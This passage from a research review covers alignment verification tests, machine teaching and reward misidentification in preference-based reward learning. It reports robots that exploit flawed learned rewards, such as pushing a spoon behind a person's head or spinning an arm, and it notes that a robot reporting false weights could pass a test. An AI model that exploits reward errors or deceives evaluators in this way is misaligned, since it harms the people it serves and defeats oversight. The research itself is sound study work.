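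The tester chooses pairs of trajectories so that answering all the pairs correctly guarantees that the weights lie in the polytope, though preferences don't reveal the weights exactly. The logarithmic figure comes from the same argument about random cuts that Brown and colleagues used for D-REX.

The theorem assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes actions that maximize some reward function, and that this reward is linear in features that the robot and the person share. Like the bounds from Bayesian REX, the test cannot account for harm that the features don't measure. The proof also assumes that the robot answers truthfully, so a robot that reported one set of weights and acted on another could pass.

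### When the tester can only see actions

Many robots cannot report a reward or compare two trajectories, so the tester can only put them in a state and see what they do. Brown and colleagues proved that no finite number of such observations can establish exact alignment without further assumptions, because a robot's policy may be partly random. For example, a robot that drops a plate 1% of the time has a 37% chance of dropping none in 100 trials.

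They tried three heuristics for choosing the states. With each, an answer is correct if the action the robot chooses is optimal under the person's reward. An exactly aligned robot therefore always passes, but a misaligned one may pass too.

| Heuristic | States it selects | Length of test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states | Those where the best action is much better than the average action | Longest, and grows with the size of the grid | Depends heavily on the chosen threshold |
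| SCOT | Those along a few highly informative trajectories | Intermediate | Nearly perfect |
| Polytope heuristic | Those behind the rows of $\Delta$ that are not redundant | Shortest | High, with more false passes than SCOT |

The critical-state heuristic often produces several questions that test the same thing. If a robot has to avoid water, every state on the shore may be critical for the same reason. SCOT, which Brown and Niekum developed for teaching, avoids much of this repetition but takes the most computation. The polytope heuristic checks a single action where the exact test would check a whole inequality, so a robot with the wrong weights can get the answer right.

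These comparisons come from random grid worlds in which every robot was misaligned. The exact tests, which used weights or trajectory preferences, never passed a misaligned robot. Because the sample included no aligned robots, the experiment could not show how often these tests would wrongly fail one.

### From an island to a driving simulator

In one grid world, a robot on an island has to reach a goal without entering the water. The person's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each land cell and −50 for each water cell. Two preference queries are enough to verify any rational robot with these features. The tester asks whether the robot prefers going to the goal over crossing more land, and whether it prefers crossing land over crossing water. Two queries were also enough in a similar world with lava in place of water.

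The driving experiment dealt with a harder case, in which people can compare trajectories but cannot write down their reward. An algorithm first asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories and samples reward functions from the posterior. The researchers then remove duplicate questions and questions where the two trajectories differ by less than $\epsilon$ in return under the average sampled reward. A robot aligned within that margin could answer the latter either way. Finally, they remove redundant questions and use the rest as the test, with the person's answers as the key.

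When the researchers generated synthetic preferences from a known reward, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. Accuracy improved little beyond 50 preferences. The researchers defined a robot as truly aligned if it agreed with the known reward on a much larger pool of questions, drawn from more than 1,000 comparisons in each run. The six questions therefore predicted the result of a much longer questionnaire, but the experiment did not check how the robots would drive.

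Such tests can be too strict because many of the questions compare two bad trajectories. A robot that would never crash does not need to rank two crashes correctly. When the researchers generated extra questions at random and answered them using the average sampled reward, almost no reward functions passed.

They also ran a pilot with real human preferences, which they supplied themselves, and the best test reached 72% accuracy, the peak across different values of $\epsilon$. They do not report how many people took part or compare the result with a baseline, but they chose the test rewards so that roughly half were aligned, which means passing every robot would have been right about half the time. To decide whether a reward was truly aligned, they looked at one optimal trajectory for it and judged whether the driving seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", since a reward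 can produce one reasonable drive and still fail in situations that the drive never reaches.

### Two questions for infinitely many environments

A robot that passes a test in one kitchen may fail in another. Brown and colleagues proved that, in principle, two queries can verify $\epsilon$-alignment across all environments that share the same states and human reward, even if the actions, transition probabilities and starting states differ. The proof doesn't require the reward to be linear in known features.

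The tester first rescales the person's reward so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. They then build two artificial environments. In each state, the robot can either stay there forever or take a gamble that sends it to the best state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the worst.

If a state has a rescaled reward of 0.6, a robot that shares the person's reward should refuse a gamble with a 58% chance of the best state and accept one with a 62% chance. The first environment offers slightly unfavorable gambles in every state, and the second offers slightly favorable ones. If the robot refuses every gamble in the first and accepts every gamble in the second, its rescaled reward must be within 0.02 of the person's in every state.

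The researchers also proved that an error of at most $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ in every state guarantees $\epsilon$-alignment in any such environment. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, an error of 0.02 corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of 0.4. The permitted error shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the tester has to calculate it from the largest discount factor they want to cover.

Each of the two queries returns the robot's entire policy for an environment, so the test is harder than the number of queries suggests. With 1,000 states, the tester has to read 1,996 decisions, two for every state except the best and the worst. The tester must also build an environment where the robot can jump from any state to the best or worst one with a precisely chosen probability, which is possible in some simulations but hardly possible in a real setting such as a hospital.

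The theorem shows why testing requires fewer policies than learning. Amin and Singh found in 2016 that the number of whole policies needed to learn another agent's reward must grow with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision. A learner has to keep narrowing down each state's reward, while a tester already knows what the reward should be and only needs to check just below and just above that value.

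### Using the same geometry to teach

The inequalities used to test a robot can also help teach one. Brown and Niekum's Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT, 2019) looks for the smallest set of demonstrations from which an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can recover a reward consistent with the teacher's policy. SCOT first finds the inequalities that define the set of consistent rewards. It then generates candidate demonstrations, finds which inequalities each one reveals, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that adds the most new ones. For example, if one demonstration reveals inequalities 1, 2 and 3, a second reveals 3 and 4, and a third reveals 4 and 5, SCOT picks the first and then the third, because the third adds two new inequalities and the second adds only one.

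SCOT teaches in a single environment, which may not be enough. If a kitchen floor is always dry, no demonstration or comparison there can show how bad a wet tile is, because changing the reward's weight on wet tiles would not change any of them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown's group, proves that if a second environment allows differences in features that the first cannot produce, then some wrong reward agrees with all possible feedback from the first environment but disagrees with feedback from the second.

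To see how much the layout matters, they generated 200 tiny grid worlds and computed which weights were consistent with all the optimal demonstrations in each. The range of consistent weights was narrow for some layouts and large for others.

Larian and colleagues' algorithm, Hierarchical SCOT (HSCOT), chooses environments and then chooses feedback within them. It first lists every distinct inequality that any available piece of feedback could reveal in the training environments. It then adds environments one at a time, each time picking the one that reveals the most uncovered inequalities, until all are covered. It selects individual pieces of feedback from those environments by the same rule.

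The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or an emergency stop. HSCOT treats an emergency stop as a judgment that staying put would be better than continuing. With up to 20 pieces of feedback in one grid world, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because each one shows that the chosen actions are at least as good as all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow them most, because they can also rank two bad trajectories. That extra information helps in learning a reward but can make an alignment test too strict.

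Larian and colleagues generated 50 environments in each of two domains and held out 10 to test the learner. They measured regret, the learned policy's average loss of return under the true reward. On 6-by-6 grid worlds, HSCOT had zero regret in the held-out environments with every type of feedback, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to clearly higher regret. When teaching with demonstrations, HSCOT used an average of 4.3 environments, compared with 5.2 for random selection.

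In a set of grid worlds with lava, held-out regret was close to zero. A separate map of all 50 lava environments shows an average regret of 0.188 after teaching with emergency stops and 0.000 with each of the other types of feedback. HSCOT is designed to continue until it covers every inequality on its list, so the lower regret is better evidence that it works than the complete coverage it achieved. The teacher in these experiments knows the true reward and never makes a mistake. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback and continuous environments to future work.

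### One wrong answer in the key

Both testing and teaching save effort by dropping redundant comparisons. In the kitchen example, a third row of (1, −2) would add nothing, because it is the sum of the other two, so any weights that pass those rows also pass this one. Brown and colleagues find redundant comparisons by removing each one in turn and solving a linear program to check whether the others imply it. This takes a lot of computation with the large sets of comparisons used for language models. *ConeCut*, a 2025 workshop paper Brown wrote with Purbid Bambroo and Ana Marasović, is about removing redundant preferences at scale.

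With strict inequalities, a single wrong preference can rule out the true reward. Suppose the person in the kitchen example reverses the second comparison by mistake, so its row becomes (0, 1). The good robot with weights (−1, −3) now fails, as would a robot with the person's own weights. A robot with weights (3, 1) passes, although it earns points for walking through puddles. Bayesian REX is less sensitive to such errors, because under the Bradley–Terry model a wrong preference makes the true reward less probable but doesn't rule it out.

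In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still use preferences to rule out reward functions, but more cautiously. Their method collects preferences in batches and assumes that no more than a set share of each batch is wrong. With a batch of 10 and an assumed share of 20%, it keeps every reward function that agrees with at least 8 of the preferences. It therefore keeps the true reward function as long as no batch contains more than two errors. It also keeps more wrong ones, so it may need more questions.

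Xie and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with computer-generated labels, some of which they flipped at random. In a walking task, raising the share of wrong labels from zero to 30% lowered their method's score from 459.4 to 417.2, and a standard preference-learning method's score from 444.4 to 277.0. They gave their method the actual error rate, which a tester would not know for a real person. But when 20% of the labels were wrong, assuming 30% made little difference, while assuming none hurt performance considerably. Random errors are also easier for correct labels to outweigh than a misunderstanding that a person repeats in every batch.

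*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (November 2026) describes a language-model method that screens comparisons one at a time. It discards a new comparison only if every inequality inferred so far contradicts it by more than a set margin. This can catch a late mistake, but may miss an early one because there is little to contradict it.

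Neither method was designed for alignment tests, where tolerating errors is harder. In the two-question island test, a tester who allowed one wrong answer would pass a robot that prefers water to land. To tolerate mistakes safely, the tester would need several overlapping questions about water, including some that a program for removing redundant questions would delete.

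## Why can an accurate learned reward still cause bad behavior?

Preference datasets and alignment tests both consist of comparisons chosen in advance, but a robot that optimizes a learned reward can end up in situations that none of those comparisons covered. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), which Brown co-authored, examines what happens then. It defines reward misidentification as learning a reward that predicts held-out preferences well but produces poor behavior when optimized.

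### How optimization exposes a wrong feature

One of their simulated robots feeds a person with a spoon. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward network received the spoon's position relative to the mouth as signed numbers, but the correct reward depended on the absolute distance. The network instead learned a reward that kept rising as the spoon continued past the mouth. In the invented numbers below, the distance left to travel becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth.

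| Spoon | Distance left (cm) | True reward (minus absolute distance) | Learned reward (minus signed distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the face | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Closer | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The two rewards are identical in front of the face, so comparing two frontal approaches can't distinguish them. They differ behind the head, where the learned reward is highest, so reinforcement learning led the robot to try to take the spoon there.

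The same thing can happen with any feature that correlates with preferred behavior in the training data. The network relies on the feature, and optimization then drives the robot into states where the correlation no longer holds. Tien and colleagues call the underlying mistake causal confusion. Testing on held-out preferences doesn't reveal the mistake if they come from the same kind of trajectories as the training data.

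A weak correlation in the training data can be enough to cause bad behavior. In Reacher, where an arm with two joints has to touch a target, the training data contained a slight correlation between joint speed and reward. If a network adds 0.1 points per unit of speed, speeds up to 5 add at most half a point, which hardly changes any prediction. A speed of 100 adds 10 points, which may outweigh missing the target. In the experiment, the arm folded up and spun very fast, even though the learned reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data.

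### Testing whether the reward was at fault

The third task was to scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward, then added random actions, as in D-REX, to get trajectories of varying quality. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 trajectories and used the true reward to label which trajectory in each pair was better. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. The researchers trained policies for a million steps and averaged the results over three random seeds.

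| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

High test accuracy rules out ordinary overfitting, but reinforcement learning might still have failed to find a policy with a high learned reward. Tien and colleagues checked this by using the learned reward to score both the bad policy and a good one they had trained on the true reward. The bad policy scored higher in Feeding (277.2 against 124.0), Reacher (45.0 against 3.4) and itch scratching (16.6 against 10.3), so a better search for high learned reward would not have led to the good policy.

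In HalfCheetah, a running task from the T-REX experiments, the policy trained on a reward learned from 52,326 preferences succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the good policy. But the good policy scored far higher under the learned reward (816.0 against 190.6), so the reward was roughly right and the search had failed to find a policy that did well on it. The researchers attribute the reward's accuracy to the simple task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

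More data raised the success rate in Feeding from 5.7% with 780 preferences to 60.3% with the full set. In itch scratching, the rate stayed below 2% at every dataset size tested.

### What makes misidentification more likely

In Reacher, the network's input included joint angles and speeds that had no effect on the true reward. Performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed such distractor features. Removing distractor features did not help in Feeding, because the true reward depended on the misleading feature there, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

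Larger reward networks did not reliably help either. Performance improved steadily with network size only on the Feeding task with the full dataset. The researchers compared a small and a large network using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions on a chosen set of states. The larger network was closer to the true reward on states in the training data (0.210, against 0.233 for the smaller network), but further from it on states the robot visited during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). The extra capacity apparently went into matching the true reward where there was data.

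Noisy preferences made policies much worse even though the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. The researchers simulated people who chose probabilistically, gave too little weight to early events, skipped pairs of bad trajectories, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The people simulated as choosing probabilistically got fewer than 3% of the pairs wrong, yet the resulting policies were far worse than those from perfect labels. Choosing the reward model with the highest validation accuracy can also lead to worse behavior, since some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

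The reward network's inputs also need to include whatever the preferences depend on. Success on the Feeding task was 97.3% when the inputs included how much food reached the mouth or fell on the floor, but 4.0% when they did not. (The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the table, probably because this test used a larger network.) Without that information, the robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without the same information, so it was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

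The robot failed at itch scratching even with perfect labels, more data, larger networks and no distractors. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received the measurements needed to detect a scratch but did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input recording whether a scratch had occurred.

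### Penalties and new preferences

Since the problem arises when the robot reaches states unlike those in the training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalizing it for doing so. They trained a second network to recognize unfamiliar states and subtracted a penalty from the reward based on that network's output. This made performance worse, because the robot could now exploit errors in the second network too.

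They also tried collecting new preferences as the robot learned. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old trajectories, and updated the reward and the policy. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the robot still performed poorly. They call this test preliminary, but it shows that adding the robot's latest mistakes to the data doesn't always fix the problem.

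In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) had somewhat more success by choosing the comparisons carefully. In some of their grid worlds, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. If the recorded agents walk to the goal and stop, calm water predicts success, and a network may learn to reward stopping anywhere. Their method, IMPEC, selects the recording whose rank would provide the most information about the reward, then places it in a complete ranking, which yields many comparisons at once. On a task with lava, the average return rose from 8.70 with ordinary preference learning to 17.65. IMPEC had the highest average on five of six tasks, but with five runs per task, the statistical evidence was modest. They also kept label noise low, and a wrong answer could misplace a recording in the ranking.

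All these results come from simulations, with labels that a program computed from a known reward. This let the researchers measure the failures exactly, but the results don't show how often the failures would occur with real people. The field often lacks tests with real people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor, who found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed from 2012 to 2024 with people other than themselves. On a physical robot, speed limits and safety stops might also prevent some extreme behavior, while imperfect sensors might cause new errors.

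### Rewards that a person can inspect

If test accuracy can't reveal a misidentified reward, a person might find the error by looking at the reward itself. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced the usual network with a small decision tree. Each branch point computes a probability of sending a state left or right, and each leaf holds a reward. The predicted reward is

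$$r(s) = \sum_\ell P^\ell(s)\, r_\ell$$

where $P^\ell(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ reaches leaf $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ is the reward there. Because the probabilities change smoothly, the tree can learn from pairwise preferences with the same Bradley–Terry loss as T-REX. After training, a robot can use this weighted average or only the reward at the most probable leaf. The single leaf is easier to explain, since a person can trace the reward through a few decisions.

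Kalra and Brown tested this on CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track. The training trajectories came from random actions, and the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. Heatmaps of the tree's three branch points showed that it rewarded an upright pole but had no clear rule about the cart's position. From the normal starting position, the policy trained on the single-leaf reward got a perfect score of 200. When the cart started at the edge of the track, that policy averaged 7.7, while one trained on the true reward averaged 172.0. A neural network reward had the same flaw, but they could discover it only by training a policy. They call this kind of failure silent misalignment, because the robot behaves well in its usual environment for the wrong reason.

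In the Atari game Beam Rider, the tree gave a low reward to states with a yellow flash. The flash appears both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life. Policies trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. T-REX produced the same behavior, and nothing indicated the problem before training.

The loss in performance from using trees varied. In grid worlds where each cell showed a handwritten digit from 0 to 3, the single-leaf reward led to 95.3% of the best possible return, compared with 99.5% for a neural network. With digits from 0 to 9, the figures were 92.9% and 97.7%, but Kalra and Brown found the deeper tree hard to interpret. In Beam Rider, the best single-leaf version averaged 189.4 points, the best weighted-average version 237.2 and T-REX 323.1. These scores are much lower than those from 2019, which came from a different training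 procedure. A person also has to know what should be in the tree to notice what is missing. Kalra and Brown noticed the missing rule about the cart because they had written the true reward.

### Asking why one trajectory is better

A preference doesn't explain itself, so several methods ask people for more information. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, collect a short reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a vector $\psi$ using a language model, and a trainable network turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi$. It then splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

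$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

Training makes the reward from $\phi_\parallel$ explain the preference. The stricter version of ReCouPLe also penalizes any difference between the two trajectories' rewards from $\phi_\perp$. In a simple example, the vectors have just two coordinates, size and color, which count equally toward the reward. The preferred trajectory is (3, 2), the other is (1, 0), and the reason concerns size. The difference of 2 in size may explain the preference, but the difference of 2 in color adds a penalty of 4, so the network learns to stop rewarding color.

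In the main test, a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same color during training, and the researchers then swapped the colors. On the picking task, ordinary preference learning predicted 54.0% of the new preferences correctly. Training on picking and placing together raised this to 60.0%, and adding reasons with ReCouPLe raised it to 82.0%. With four tasks, ReCouPLe was best or tied for best on three, but on pulling it reached 86.0%, compared with 91.3% for a simpler method that also used reasons. When only a quarter of the preferences came with reasons, ReCouPLe was still fairly accurate, at 78.3% on picking. Policies trained on its rewards also generally succeeded more often.

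These experiments used simulated robots and reasons written by a program. Reasons from people may be wrong or incomplete, and even a correct one might not have helped the feeding robot, because "the spoon got closer to the mouth" fits both signed and absolute distance whenever the spoon approaches from the front.

### Asking about neglected features

A robot can also look for gaps in what people have taught it. Suppose someone demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup and always keeps it upright, but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to find features that the demonstrations may have neglected. The robot names the feature it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations. It then uses the new demonstrations for that feature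 and the old ones for everything else.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Before asking for more demonstrations, the robot named the neglected feature, showed its current behavior or gave no guidance. On a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories, results improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when it showed its behavior and by 0.018 when it gave no guidance. Much of this advantage came from weighting demonstrations by how much to trust them for each feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. They also ensured that the robot always named the right feature.

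A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with pairwise preferences. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the questions that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In simulation, this improved the true reward of the selected trajectories by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active preference learning. The largest gain was 30.8%.

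In a study with another 12 people, both the new starting point and telling people which feature to consider significantly improved the result. But in simulations with only one neglected feature, the benefit of naming it peaked early, then declined. Answers about the laptop alone don't show how much it matters relative to keeping the cup upright. Both methods also start from a list of candidate features, so the robot can't ask about a feature that isn't on the list.

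### When the person is mistaken

Asking a person more questions may not help if they misunderstand how the environment works. Someone who wrongly believes that a kitchen robot drops wet plates may prefer runs where it dries each plate before lifting it. A standard reward learner would infer that they value drying itself.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this effect in a randomized trial with 211 people. They taught participants how movement worked in a grid world, then used written instructions to change what participants believed about it. These beliefs influenced participants' feedback, whether they compared trajectories, corrected them or decided when to switch the robot off.

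Asking a person for a reason could expose a mistaken belief if someone checked whether the reason was true. ReCouPLe does not check this, so if the person explained that wet plates slip, it would train the reward to depend on that mistaken belief.
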